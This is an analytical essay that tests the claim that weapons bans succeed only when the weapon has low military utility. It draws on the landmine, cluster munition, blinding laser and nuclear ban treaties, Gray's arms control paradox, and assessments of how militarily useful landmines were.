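# Low military utility as a precondition for successful weapons bans

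## The claim, the treaties and what counts as success

Since 1868, when a group of states renounced exploding bullets, governments have tried many times to ban particular weapons by treaty. Some of these bans have lasted, and others collapsed in the next war. One explanation, the low-utility claim, is that a weapons ban succeeds only if the states concerned lose little by giving the weapon up. Its supporters usually cite anti-personnel landmines, cluster munitions and blinding lasers, which are banned by treaty and which, they argue, most armies could manage without. They contrast these with nuclear weapons, which are also banned by treaty. None of the nine states that possess nuclear weapons has joined that treaty, because those states think their security depends on keeping them.

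The loss here is of military utility, meaning how much more a weapon helps a state achieve its military aims than the best substitute the treaty still permits. A deadly weapon can have low utility in this sense if a legal substitute works nearly as well.

The argument has since entered debates about artificial intelligence. Crootof (2015), in *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent*, used it against campaigners who took the laser ban as a model for banning autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human operator. Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, applied a milder form to military AI in general. If the claim is right, limits on advanced AI (the most capable general-purpose systems and their expected successors) have poor prospects, because governments expect large economic and strategic gains from these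 systems.

### The argument in steps

Laid out as premises and a conclusion, the claim runs like this:

1. A government gives up a weapon, and goes on doing without it, only if it expects to lose little by doing so.
2. What it loses is the weapon's military utility.
3. A ban succeeds only if the states concerned, meaning those that hold the weapon or would otherwise acquire it, give it up and go on doing without it.
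4. Therefore a ban succeeds only if the weapon has low military utility for the states concerned.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so a critic has to dispute one of them. Premise 2 looks the easiest to dispute. A government that gives up a useful weapon in exchange for its rival doing the same may lose little on balance, and a government that keeps a widely hated weapon damages its reputation. Premise 3 is nearly true by definition, but only once we have decided what "succeeds" means.

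The argument also becomes circular if an analyst concludes that landmines had little utility from the fact that governments gave them up. Every successful ban would then count as proof that the weapon had little utility, and no case could disprove the claim. A fair test needs separate evidence of the weapon's value, such as armies' plans, purchases and training before anyone proposed a ban.

The claim can be read more or less strongly. The form above makes low utility a *necessary* condition, which implies that no ban on a highly valued weapon will succeed, so one clear counterexample would refute it. Chemical weapons are the usual candidate. Scharre and Lamberth point out that the mere threat of gas makes enemy soldiers fight in masks and protective gear, which slows them down and worsens their aim, yet most states have refrained from using gas.

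It is hard to defend the claim that low utility is also a *sufficient* condition, so that a useless weapon would be banned with little effort. Human Rights Watch's *Growing international movement against killer robots* (2017) describes civil society as the driving force behind the bans on blinding lasers, landmines and cluster munitions. Human Rights Watch helped to run those campaigns and has a reason to rate them highly, but if its account is even half right, low utility was not enough to secure these bans without considerable campaigning.

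Scharre and Lamberth hold the modest version of the claim, that low utility only *raises the odds* of a ban. They rank military value above every other influence on whether states want arms control, and they observe that most successful bans concern weapons that were not particularly effective. But they call it "oversimplified" to conclude that no weapon with military value can be banned. Refuting a claim about odds takes a comparison across many cases rather than a single counterexample, and there have not been many weapons bans.

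If low military utility is necessary for a ban to succeed, diplomats seeking limits on AI, which their governments value highly, are probably wasting their time. But if low utility only makes success more likely, their job is hard but possible, and they have good reason to study what else affected the success of past bans.

### The weapons and how the treaties came about

The *Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995) covers lasers "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness to the naked eye or to an eye behind ordinary glasses. It is Protocol IV to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 framework treaty to which states attach protocols on particular weapons. Parties may not use these lasers or transfer them to anyone, but unlike the other three treaties, the protocol does not ban making or storing them. The CCW's members adopted it in Vienna on 13 October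 1995, before any army had used such a laser in combat, and it entered into force in 1998, as vLex's *Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* records. The CCW works by consensus, so any government present could have blocked the protocol.

An anti-personnel mine is a small explosive charge that a person sets off by stepping on, touching or coming near it. Soldiers lay mines by hand or scatter them from aircraft, rockets and, lately, drones. Mines work unattended, which makes them useful to a thinly stretched army, and they keep working long after the army has left. According to the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium's online course unit *Humanitarian Arms Control I*, mines were still killing and maiming thousands of civilians in the late 1980s and early 1990s, as the conflicts of the Cold War wound down. Campaigners responded with what people now call humanitarian disarmament, which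 means banning or limiting weapons because of the harm they do to people. Campaigns and smaller states usually lead these efforts, whereas Cold War arms control was mostly a matter for the two superpowers, who wanted a stable balance between their arsenals.

The CCW's members tightened their rules on mines in 1996 but could not agree on a ban. Canada then invited every government that wanted a full ban to negotiate one outside the CCW, and in about a year they produced the Mine Ban Treaty of 1997. It prohibits members from using, producing, stockpiling or transferring anti-personnel mines, and requires them to destroy their stocks, clear mined land and help victims.

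Cluster munitions are bombs, shells, rockets or missiles that open in the air and scatter explosive submunitions over a wide area, so a commander can hit a spread-out target with one round instead of many. Human Rights Watch (2026), writing on the release of the yearly *Cluster Munition Monitor*, objects that the weapon cannot separate soldiers from civilians across so wide an area, and that many submunitions fail to explode and lie in the ground much as mines do. Their use in Kosovo, Afghanistan, Iraq and, in 2006, Lebanon set off another campaign for a ban. Once again the CCW did not produce one, and this time Norway gathered the willing states. They adopted the Convention on Cluster Munitions in May 2008, and it entered into force in August 2010. Scharre and Lamberth think the landmine treaty probably made this one possible.

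The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (TPNW) came out of a 2017 United Nations conference that could decide by vote, so it could adopt a text even though every nuclear-armed state was absent. The TPNW is the broadest of the four treaties. Article 1, reprinted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), commits members "never under any circumstances" to develop, test, produce, possess, stockpile, transfer or receive nuclear weapons. The treaty took effect in January 2021.

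Negotiating by consensus brings in the states that hold the weapon, but any one of them can weaken or block the text. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5* (2025) describes CCW meetings at which some governments prevented substantial debate by refusing to confirm the rules of procedure. Willing states that break away can write a strict text quickly, but the governments with the most to lose do not join. So a treaty's membership partly reflects how its sponsors chose to negotiate it, in addition to anything it may indicate about the weapon.

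### Who is in and who is out

Counts of a treaty's members can mistakenly include states that have only signed it. Signing declares an intention to join, but a state is bound by the full terms only once it ratifies the treaty, or accedes to it if it did not sign in time. In September 2026, Human Rights Watch wrote that 124 countries were "members" of the Convention on Cluster Munitions. That figure combines the 112 parties and 12 signatories listed on the convention's status page.

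Adding signatories to parties also makes the nuclear ban look more widely accepted than it is. When its first review conference opened on 30 November 2026, the president of the UN General Assembly said the treaty had 75 parties and 26 signatories, according to UA.News' *First conference to review nuclear weapons ban treaty opens at UN* (2026). Together they make up a narrow majority of the world's 197 states, but the parties alone make up 38 per cent.

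The laser protocol has 111 parties out of the 128 states in the CCW, according to the UN disarmament office's list (UNODA, *High Contracting Parties and Signatories CCW*, 2025). The mine treaty has the widest membership of the four, with 162 parties in the count that Human Rights Watch (2026) gave in November with the new *Landmine Monitor*. 35 states are outside it, according to Boursorama's *Menaces sur le traité d'interdiction des mines antipersonnel* (2026). Humanity & Inclusion (2026) names 18 states outside the cluster convention that produce cluster munitions or reserve the right to.

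| Treaty | Adopted | Parties at the latest count | Main holders or producers outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCW Protocol IV (blinding lasers) | 1995 | 111 (March 2025) | No known user in war; Iran, North Korea, Myanmar and Syria are outside the CCW altogether |
| Mine Ban Treaty | 1997 | 162 (November 2026) | China, India, Israel, Myanmar, North Korea, Russia, South Korea, United States |
| Convention on Cluster Munitions | 2008 | 112 (September 2026) | Brazil, China, India, Iran, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan, Russia, South Korea, Türkiye, Ukraine, United States |
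| TPNW (nuclear weapons) | 2017 | 75 (November 2026) | All nine possessors: China, France, India, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan, Russia, United Kingdom, United States |

### Three yardsticks of success

The lowest standard for success is that states adopt a text, and all four treaties meet it. Human Rights Watch used roughly this standard in 2017 when it counted six internationally banned weapons: poison gas, biological weapons, chemical weapons, blinding lasers, landmines and cluster munitions. Nobody who defends the low-utility claim can accept this standard, because it would make the claim false. In 2017 more than a hundred governments voted for a complete ban on nuclear weapons, which their possessors value above all other weapons.

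A stricter test is whether the states that use and produce the weapon join. Crootof, quoted by Scharre and Lamberth, argues that it is difficult to call a ban successful when the vast majority of states ratify it but those that make or use the weapon do not. Protocol IV does well on this test, since China, Russia and the United States have all accepted it. No state that possesses nuclear weapons has joined the nuclear ban.

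Landmines and cluster munitions fall in between. Human Rights Watch reports that 94 countries have finished destroying their stocks of anti-personnel mines, more than 55 million mines in total. DanChurchAid (2026) counts 42 parties that have destroyed their declared cluster munitions. So both treaties drew in many states that had the weapons. But 15 states outside the mine treaty make mines or keep the option of making them, including several with armies among the largest in the world.

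Taken literally, Crootof's standard would make the mine treaty a doubtful success at best, but she does not seem to apply it that strictly. In her 2015 article, she groups landmines with chemical and biological weapons as cases where bans succeeded in stigmatizing a weapon, meaning that they made using or keeping it damaging to a state's politics and reputation. A treaty can do that even if the main producers don't join.

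Mixed membership can also be consistent with the low-utility claim. If the claim is right, the states with the most use for a weapon should stay out while the rest join, and a treaty that 162 governments accept and Russia ignores may fit that pattern well. Whether it does depends on how useful each government thought the weapon was, which a single verdict on the whole treaty hides.

Scharre and Lamberth judge arms control by whether states restrain what weapons they develop, how many they build, where they deploy them or how they use them. By this standard, an agreement that restrains nobody has failed, however many governments signed it. They treat success as a matter of degree and allow for some violators. They also count restraint without a treaty, so the conduct of non-members matters too.

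By this measure, the mine ban has a strong record among its members but a worsening one overall. Of the 162 parties, 157 report that they hold no stocks. Yet five European members left in 2025 and 2026, Ukraine has used mines while still bound by the treaty, and non-members Iran, Myanmar, North Korea and Russia have also used them. The United States never joined but for a time limited its own use of mines, and the Trump administration reversed those limits in 2025, as Common Dreams' *Global Landmine Ban Treaty Faces Greatest Threat in Decades as Casualties Surge* (2026) reports. The *Landmine Monitor* now lists the United States as a "possible" user, but the evidence Common Dreams quotes for this concerns anti-vehicle mines dropped in Iran in March 2026, which the treaty does not cover.

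The gap between members and non-members is wider for cluster munitions. Human Rights Watch knows of no confirmed use by any party since states adopted the convention in 2008. Iran, Myanmar, Russia, Thailand and Ukraine, all outside the convention, used them between mid-2025 and mid-2026. Cluster munitions killed or injured at least 1,063 people in 2025, one of the highest yearly totals the campaign has recorded. The members' record doesn't show how many of them would have used the weapon without a treaty.

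That doubt is even larger for blinding lasers, which have the best record. As of 2015, Crootof could find no violation by any party and no use in war by anyone. But armies had not been using these lasers before the ban either, so the protocol had no existing practice to end. It may have prevented one from starting, but nobody can observe that directly, and a defender of the low-utility claim will answer that armies did not want the weapon enough to start using it.

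Nuclear-armed states still have more than 12,000 warheads, and the General Assembly's president expects the world's arsenal to grow. Arms Control Association's *The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons At A Glance* (2025) concedes that the treaty will not eliminate any weapons by itself, and argues instead that nuclear arms will gradually lose legitimacy. Stigma did build up around chemical weapons over decades, so this hope has some basis. But nine years after the vote, supporters cannot yet point to a warhead that any of these states gave up because of the treaty.

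## How a government weighs giving up a weapon

*Regulation-Tolerant Weapons, Regulation-Resistant Weapons and the Law of War* (Watts, 2015) identifies six properties that make states more or less willing to regulate a weapon. *The Killer Robots Are Here* (Crootof, 2015) lists eight traits that successful weapons bans tend to share. Scharre and Lamberth built on both lists and sorted their own factors into *desirability*, which is how much states want a limit, and *feasibility*, which is whether a limit could hold if they wanted one.

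| Consideration | Watts | Crootof | Scharre and Lamberth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military value | Effectiveness | Weapon is ineffective; other means do the same job | Military value |
| Suffering and harm to civilians | Wounds that army doctors can or cannot treat | Superfluous injury; inherently indiscriminate effects | Perceived horribleness |
| Threat to the existing order | Disruptiveness | None | Part of perceived horribleness |
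| How new or widespread the weapon is | Novelty; deployment | None | Bears on the number of states needed |
| Public opinion | Notoriety | Public concern and civil society | None |
| Earlier rules | None | Prior regulation | Earlier successes with similar weapons |
| The treaty's terms | None | Clear and narrow prohibition | Clarity; ability to comply; ability to verify |
| Which states take part | None | Sufficient state commitment | Number of states needed |

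Military value is prominent in all three lists, but only two of them rank it first. Watts says effectiveness "may be" the most important factor. Scharre and Lamberth say it is, and they attribute much the same ranking to Crootof. But she leaves her eight traits unweighted and calls states' commitment to a ban the best indicator of its success. That indicator is not much help in making predictions, because the other traits are supposed to explain states' commitment. Still, she finds that most failed bans covered weapons that were extremely effective and did something no other weapon of the time could do.

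Watts divides effectiveness into access and dominance. Access is the ability to reach enemy forces that other weapons cannot. Burning liquid gets into bunkers and trenches, and he thinks this is largely why states agreed only to keep incendiary weapons away from concentrations of civilians, despite intense campaigns to outlaw them. Dominance is the capacity to decide a battle or a war. Nuclear weapons are his main example, and he expects any new weapon with comparable power to be just as hard to regulate.

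Scharre and Lamberth argue that a state deciding whether it wants a limit weighs the weapon's military value against its horribleness, and its wish to keep the weapon against its wish to restrain its enemies. Whether the limit is feasible then depends on four things. States need a clear line, such as "no gas". They need to be able to keep to it, which submarine crews could not do when the rules required them to surface and warn a merchant ship that might be armed. They need some way to see whether others comply, though satellites may be enough without inspectors. Finally, an agreement is more likely to succeed if it needs fewer states.

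None of these scholars holds that low utility is strictly necessary for a successful ban. Crootof writes that it is "not entirely accurate" to conclude that effective weapons can never be banned, and Scharre and Lamberth call a similar conclusion "oversimplified". Watts allows that politics, culture or religion may outweigh the weapon's own characteristics. He adds that states that refuse to ban a weapon may still accept limits on its use.

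The lists also differ on weapons that threaten to upset the balance of power. Scharre and Lamberth count such a threat as a reason for states to want a ban, while Watts counts it as a sign that a ban will fail, because leading powers have repeatedly tried to outlaw such weapons and almost never succeeded. The medieval church could not suppress the crossbow, which threatened mounted nobles, and Britain could not get rid of the submarine. Both views can be right because the leading power and its challengers value the weapon differently, so it has no single utility.

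### Four meanings of "utility"

Writers on weapons bans use the word for at least four different things, and poison gas shows how far apart they can be.

The first is the weapon's absolute effect, or what it does to the enemy. Gas is useful by this measure because it kills and injures soldiers and forces the survivors to fight in masks.

"Military utility" can also mean a weapon's advantage over its substitutes, which is the sense used here. Watts thinks gas does badly on this measure. It can seep into defences, but it costs more than portable incendiaries, takes longer to work, lingers on the ground and may blow back on the troops who released it. An army that gives up gas but keeps its flamethrowers may therefore lose little. Crootof argues more generally that states are more willing to give up a weapon when another one achieves the same objective.

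A government also considers whether the weapon gives it an advantage over rivals. If both armies have gas, both fight in masks, and neither may be any closer to winning. Even a very effective weapon that is hard to replace can give nobody an edge once everybody has it. But a weapon with modest effects can matter a great deal to the only state that has it.

A weapon's military utility varies from state to state. Crootof reports that many scholars attribute the bans on chemical and biological weapons to the weapons' low value for powerful states, which had newer weapons to use instead. A poorer state without those newer weapons might find the banned ones more useful.

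Confusing these meanings can lead people to overestimate or underestimate what states lose by giving up a weapon. Because gas is deadly, a critic may conclude that states gave up something valuable, even though they had good substitutes. A defender may conclude that states would hardly miss a weapon that gives no side a lasting lead, even though any state that disarmed alone would be in serious trouble.

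### A rule for joining

A simple inequality can show how these considerations fit together. It is an illustration made up for this purpose, not a formula from the literature, and its numbers measure nothing real. Suppose a government joins a ban if

B + pA > U + C

Here B is the humanitarian and reputational benefit of joining, which the government gets regardless of what its rivals do. A is what it gains if its rivals give up the weapon, and p is the chance that they do. U is the military utility it loses, and C is the burden of compliance, such as destroying stocks and admitting inspectors.

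Suppose B is 5, C is 1, and no rival will join, so p is zero. A state that would lose 2 in utility joins, because 5 is more than 2 + 1, but a state that would lose 8 stays out, because 5 is less than 8 + 1. When p is zero, a state joins only if U is smaller than B minus C, which is 4 here. This is roughly the claim that successful bans require low military utility.

If A is 10 instead, the second state compares 5 + 10p with 9. It values the weapon as much as before, but it will now give it up if p, the chance that its rivals do the same, exceeds 0.4. In general, p has to exceed (U + C − B) / A. If A were only 3, the threshold would be 4/3, so the state wouldn't join even if it were certain that its rivals would.

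Campaigners mostly try to raise B. If they raise it from 5 to 10, the second state joins even though no rival does, because 10 is more than 9. Watts's account of landmines fits this pattern. He describes them as effective and widely deployed, which should have made them hard to ban, and credits patient lobbying with overcoming that obstacle.

The term pA counts in favour of joining only if the rivals' restraint depends on the state's own. If they would give up the weapon anyway, the government could stay out, keep its weapon and still get A. In war, at least, restraint does seem to depend on the other side. Lamberth and Scharre's *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* cites a study by the political scientist James Morrow of 48 wars between states from 1900 to 1991. Morrow found that when one side violated the laws of war, the other almost always followed, and he concluded that "unilateral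 restraint is rare". That gives a government a reason to care about reciprocity, but it also suggests that a government cannot raise p much just by setting a good example.

New members can raise p or B for the states still outside. Crootof describes a possible snowball effect, in which each government that renounces a weapon makes others more willing to follow. If a hundred distant or friendly countries join, they may strengthen the stigma and so raise B, but they do little for p, which depends on the few states that the government fears.

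Inspections raise both p and C. If the second state puts p at 0.3, it stays out, because 5 + 3 is less than 9. If inspections raise p to 0.6 and C to 2, it joins, because 11 is more than 10. But if they raise C to 4, it stays out again, because 11 is less than 12. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, whom Lamberth and Scharre quote, explain that C can be this high because an inspector who can confirm that a state is keeping the agreement may also discover weaknesses that a rival could exploit in war.

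U can also change. Part of a weapon's value often lies in deterring the enemy from using the same weapon, and that part disappears if the enemy gives it up. If deterrence accounts for half of the second state's 8, the state loses only 4 when its rivals disarm. Its expected loss is then 8 − 4p, and the threshold for p falls from 0.4 to about 0.29, assuming that A does not already include the same benefit. But a weapon may become more valuable to a state that secretly keeps some after everyone else has destroyed theirs, because nobody can retaliate in kind, and this can tempt states to cheat.

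Governments also have to guess at U, especially when a weapon is new. Scharre and Lamberth think newness can make a weapon either harder or easier to give up. A state may not want to renounce a weapon before knowing how useful it is, but it may also find it easier to renounce one that its army does not yet depend on and that no department has started to defend. Watts finds a similarly mixed record for new weapons.

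### What could prove the claim wrong

The joining rule can become circular in the same way as the low-utility claim, because if we infer U from a government's decision, any decision will fit the rule. The scholarly lists show that this is a real danger.

Chemical weapons are the clearest case of disputed utility. Watts suggests that the bans on chemical and biological weapons may reflect their relative ineffectiveness as much as the suffering they cause. Crootof, writing in the same year, says that chemical weapons "have proven their utility in many situations" and treats the ban as an exception to the rule that effective weapons escape prohibition. The same ban is therefore evidence for the low-utility claim in one article and against it in the other. Watts also has an argument that doesn't depend on the ban, which is that gas did not offer a way to win the First World War. But that is a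 demanding test, and most weapons that armies are keen to keep would fail it too.

The military utility of landmines is also disputed. Watts codes them as effective, and Crootof calls the mine treaty another "possible exception" because the United States had insisted that mines were valuable and then, in 2014, moved towards the treaty's terms. But she also cites the legal scholar Bonnie Docherty, who attributes the treaty's success partly to the declining military utility of mines. Whether the treaty counts for or against the claim that successful bans require low military utility depends on whose assessment of mines we accept.

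Assessments of a weapon's utility written after a ban are especially weak evidence. Once armies stop buying a weapon and training with it, they get worse at using it and find substitutes, so the ban itself lowers the weapon's utility. People also come to describe the weapon differently. Crootof notes that military manuals now tend to say that biological weapons are prohibited because they are indiscriminate, rather than because a treaty forbids them. Assessments from before a ban also need some care, because the people who write them often want a particular result. Watts observes that campaigners now publish detailed studies arguing that the weapon they want banned does not work well. Armies that want to keep the weapon have the opposite incentive.

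A counterexample to the strong form of the claim would be a weapon that governments had bought in quantity and built into their war plans before anyone proposed a ban, that had no permitted substitute of nearly equal value, and that they nonetheless gave up under a ban. They would also have to keep doing without it even when complying harmed their interests, because the claim covers lasting compliance as well as the initial decision to give up the weapon.

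A defender of the claim might answer that such a state still "lost little" because its rivals disarmed too. In terms of the rule, this redefines the loss as U minus pA. The claim then means only that governments join treaties when they expect a net benefit, which hardly anyone disputes. The pessimistic conclusion also no longer follows, because a government could accept a ban on a weapon it values highly as long as its rivals accepted it too.

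The appendix to Crootof's article reviews nine classes of weapon or warfare, from crossbows to blinding lasers, and she draws eight traits from that history. With so few cases and so many traits, several explanations will fit about equally well. We may learn more by comparing states within one treaty. More than 190 governments had to decide whether to join the mine ban, and their borders, enemies and stocks of mines differed widely. If those with the most use for mines joined as readily as the rest, that would be strong evidence against the claim that low military utility improves a ban's odds of success.

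### Gray's paradox

The late strategist Colin Gray thought that relations between states mattered more than the properties of any weapon. According to the online library catalogue LibraryCat, the "Arms Control Paradox" in his 1992 book *House of Cards* is that the more motivated nations are to fight one another, the less interest they have in arms control. Bauer, who does not share this view, summarizes it as arms control being "impossible when needed and not necessary when possible". Trachtenberg (2025) writes in *Why Arms Control Must Fail* that the United States neither wants nor needs treaties to limit British and French weapons. It might want such treaties with Russia and China, but he argues that their aims make any worthwhile agreement impossible.

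Gray had moved toward this view in a 1982 essay, reprinted in *On Deterrence, Defense and Arms Control* (2026). American officials, he complained, treated the arms race as a system they could regulate separately from politics. They assumed that both superpowers wanted to spend less on arms and agree on a ceiling. He thought only the United States did. In his view, geopolitical and ideological antagonism drove the rivalry, so a treaty that dealt only with weapons would not address its cause. In 1982 he left open whether arms control had to wait for a change in the Soviet system. By 1992, according to the catalogue summary, he had concluded that arms control could never work.

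The joining rule shows why the paradox is a serious challenge. Friendly states do not fear each other's weapons, so A is close to zero. Between enemies A is large, but p is close to zero because each doubts that the other will comply, and U is high because war looks likely. In both cases pA is small, so reciprocity cannot sustain a ban on a weapon that states value.

But most rivals are somewhere between those extremes. Scharre and Lamberth point out that the United States and the Soviet Union concluded several successful treaties despite their hostility, partly because only two parties had to agree. Trachtenberg disputes that the treaties succeeded, arguing that Moscow used the 1972 treaty on missile defences to hold back American technology and that its greatest buildup of large missiles for striking American forces came afterwards. Even if he is right, his objection is that one side got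 the better of the deal, which is different from the paradox that enemies cannot agree. He allows for both problems when he calls such agreements "either impossible to conclude or unlikely to benefit" the United States. Under the rule, each government must expect some gain, but they need not share the same goals or gain equally.

Recent events give Gray's side more support. Rose Gottemoeller, who led the American negotiations for the New START treaty on long-range nuclear forces, argued in 2025 for parallel talks with Russia and China. She argued that all three countries could benefit from predictable arsenals even if they were not friends, a view Trachtenberg quotes in order to reject. But in April of that year the Kremlin's spokesman said it was "very difficult to imagine" negotiations beginning. New START has since expired, and Dodge (2026), in *Enduring Arms Control Myths*, was still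 asking in August what might follow it.

Gray's paradox can also become circular. In his foreword to Dodge's study, Keith Payne writes that arms control can move forward if hostilities ease. If so, a defender of the paradox can answer any successful treaty between rivals by saying that their relations must have improved first. A fair test would need a measure of hostility taken before the negotiations. Most of the recent restatements of the paradox also come from one institute, so they are not independent sources. Gray and Payne co-founded the National Institute for Public Policy, which published Dodge, Trachtenberg, and Payne and Trachtenberg (2023), *Arms Control in the Emerging Deterrence Context*.

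The history after the Cold War fits half of the paradox, since better relations did make formal treaties seem less necessary. According to *Rethinking the Unthinkable* (2019), many people who had strongly supported binding treaties between the superpowers decided in the 1990s that joint projects and voluntary openness would reduce nuclear dangers faster. That does not mean the earlier treaties had been impossible or useless.

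Why states need arms control also matters. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) argues that much of the literature names goals such as "peace" or "stability" without explaining how limiting a particular weapon would achieve them. In reply to Gray, Bauer argues that arms control remains useful partly because its role has expanded, and she counts measures such as exchanging information and building confidence as part of it. Enemies give up less by agreeing to these measures than by disarming, because each side keeps its weapons and U is close to zero.

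Half of the paradox does not apply to humanitarian disarmament. Gray was writing about rivals who limit their arsenals for their own security. A landmine treaty can do some good even among states that have no quarrel with each other, because mines left from an old war keep injuring people who live nearby. Such a treaty can therefore be needed even where it is possible. But the other half of the paradox still applies, because if a member comes to fear an invasion, U may rise well above anything B can offset.

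## Landmines: what armies thought they were worth

In January 1994 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) invited military experts from a range of governments to Geneva to discuss anti-personnel mines. They agreed unanimously that the mine was a legitimate weapon and that they knew of no viable alternative. At another ICRC meeting in Geneva in February 1996, a different group of officers agreed unanimously that the military value of these mines was questionable and that governments should get rid of them.

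The ICRC's *Anti-personnel Landmines* (1996) describes both meetings. The first group defended their own armies' practices. By the time the second group met, their host had come out in favour of a ban, and the participants spoke only for themselves. Since experts could disagree this sharply, we should judge what governments gave up under the Mine Ban Treaty by what mines do for an army and what else could do the same job, rather than by whether soldiers thought mines were "useful".

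### What mines do in a defence

Armies normally use minefields together with other weapons to stop an attack. The mines slow the attackers and steer them towards ground that the defenders' machine guns, tanks and artillery can easily hit. Soldiers call this "canalizing" the enemy, and the Congressional Research Service's *Landmines* lists it as one of the weapon's historical uses. Armies also mix anti-personnel mines in with anti-tank mines so that enemy engineers can't easily remove the anti-tank mines by hand.

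To be effective, a minefield needs troops to watch it and fire on anyone who enters. In the former Rhodesia, infiltrators with shovels needed about two hours to get through a border minefield 25 metres wide. The government's forces widened it to 300 metres and then to two kilometres, but people still crossed it. Vernon Joynt, a South African mine-clearance specialist whom the ICRC consulted, estimated that a person crossing a traditional minefield has only about a 10 per cent chance of stepping on an anti-personnel mine, assuming three such mines per metre of front. Chinese infantry in Korea and young Iranian volunteers in the war with Iraq accepted the risk and kept advancing.

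Mines are less useful to a thinly stretched army because minefields need guards. Rain, erosion and passing animals also damage minefields, and soldiers have to go back in to replace the mines and are sometimes injured. In Vietnam, American forces lost many troops to their own mines.

Casualty counts may miss much of a mine's effect, however. Roy and Friesen (1999), in *Historical Uses of Antipersonnel Landmines*, a research note for Canada's defence department, observe that the psychological effects are hard to record in statistics. In the American Civil War, they write, mines made attackers cautious, and the psychological damage far exceeded the casualties. Civilians react even more strongly. The Mozambican village of Mapulenge, the centre of a community of about 10,000 people, stood empty for four years because it was reputed to be heavily mined. A clearance team that worked there for three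 months found four mines.

Other obstacles can serve some of the same purposes as landmines. Barbed wire covered by aimed fire delays infantry about as well, though it takes a lot of labour to put up and maintain. In the 1990s several armies were already using fences with sensors, including in the Punjab and on the Golan Heights. South Africa protected a border with explosive charges mounted on posts six metres high. When a sensor went off, a soldier in an armoured post decided whether to fire, and the army could switch the system off to let farmers and cattle through. Armies with good surveillance could also spot an advance early and shell it.

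But these substitutes cost money and need people to operate them, while a basic mine cost about three dollars. According to the ICRC, the American and British armies had both looked for alternatives without success. The ICRC accepts that no single substitute does everything armies want from an anti-personnel mine, but argues that the mine may not do all of it either.

The treaty also allows two useful kinds of weapon. Parties may keep anti-vehicle mines, including those with anti-handling devices, which explode when someone tampers with them. The online course unit from the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium describes this as the one concession to military requirements. Parties may also keep charges that a soldier sets off deliberately, so the Claymore, which sprays metal fragments in one direction, is legal unless it is set to go off by tripwire.

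The exemption for anti-handling devices helped armies more if their anti-vehicle mines already had such devices built in, because they could go on protecting those mines after the ban. The United States relied heavily on mixed systems, in which separate anti-personnel mines protect the anti-vehicle mines. Its main air-dropped type, Gator, scattered 72 anti-tank and 22 anti-personnel mines from each Air Force bomb. Those 22 mines are illegal under the treaty's definition, even when they protect anti-tank mines.

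### What the assessments found

Three years before the treaty, the Pentagon received a sceptical assessment, *The Military Utility of Landmines* (Biddle, 1994). Biddle directed the study at the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research centre that works for the US government. The study found anti-personnel mines substantially less useful than anti-tank mines, but it did not call them worthless. It concluded that they could be valuable enough to rule out arms control only under demanding assumptions about future wars.

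Those assumptions are that the attackers will get close to the defenders' positions, that their infantry will leave their vehicles and assault on foot, and that the infantry and armoured vehicles will manoeuvre separately. If artillery stops the attack at a distance, nobody reaches the mines. Infantry who stay inside armoured vehicles are largely protected from a charge designed to injure a foot. And if the infantry keep pace with their tanks, anti-tank mines that hold up the tanks will delay the infantry too.

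Patrick Blagden, a retired British brigadier who had advised the United Nations on mine clearance, reviewed 26 conflicts since 1940 for the ICRC, using published sources. He found none in which anti-personnel mines had played a major role in deciding the outcome. By August 1997, 55 serving and retired officers from 19 countries had endorsed the conclusions. They included a former head of the Canadian armed forces and the British commander in the 1991 Gulf War. Twelve of the 55 were Peruvian, and none came from the United States, Russia, China or either Korea.

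Whether a weapon decided a war is as demanding a test for mines as it was for poison gas. The ICRC's president had also called for a total ban in 1994, before the organisation commissioned the study in 1995, according to a later ICRC statement. That doesn't make Blagden's findings wrong, but he was working for an organisation that had already taken a position. Tollefsen and Evans, who are ICRC staff, have since argued in *Do anti-personnel mines still have military utility in modern warfare?* that new technology has made the mines even less relevant.

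Some senior officers reached similar conclusions from experience. Alfred Gray, a former commandant of the US Marine Corps, said he knew of no case in Korea, South-East Asia, Panama or the Gulf in which American mines had truly channelled the enemy into a killing zone. In April 1996 fifteen retired American officers published an open letter to President Clinton in the *New York Times*, arguing that a ban would be militarily responsible as well as humane. The signatories included Norman Schwarzkopf, the coalition commander in the Gulf War.

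General Hugh Beach, a British engineer who had cleared mines in Europe in 1944, told Parliament in 1995 that anti-personnel mines made anti-tank minefields slightly more useful and slightly harder to breach. He thought these effects were real but "not worth the candle" given the suffering the mines caused. He was weighing military value against harm. In terms of the joining rule, he thought B was larger than U, and he might have thought so even if U had been somewhat higher. The ICRC's best-known conclusion, that the mines' limited utility is "far outweighed" by the harm they do to people, also weighs one against the other. Someone can agree with both statements and still think an army would lose something by giving up the mines.

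The Gulf War was the United States' largest test of modern scatterable mines. *Military Operations* (2002), a report by the congressional audit office GAO, found that American forces took over 2.2 million mines to the region and used about 118,000. Aircraft dropped nearly all of these, partly to hamper Iraqi troops and mobile missile launchers. The Defense Department gave the auditors no evidence that the mines had killed an enemy soldier, destroyed any equipment or restricted Iraqi movements. Some American commanders were reluctant to use mines because they feared killing their own troops or blocking their own advance.

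These findings are often poorly suited to arguments about the mine ban. GAO stated that it was not assessing the military utility of mines, and fewer than a quarter of the mines used were anti-personnel mines. The lack of evidence about the mines' effects also doesn't show that they had none, because an air force that scatters mines over enemy territory may never find out what happened there. Lane Evans, a congressman who had sponsored a law restricting American use of anti-personnel mines, requested the report.

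GAO's figures also show that the ICRC understated coalition casualties from mines. Blagden wrote that Iraq laid an estimated 9 million mines in Kuwait and that few coalition casualties, if any, were due to mines. GAO counted 81 American casualties from mines, of whom 12 died. The 81 made up only 6 per cent of American casualties in the war. The records attribute 35 of them to Iraqi mines and do not identify the type of mine in the other cases.

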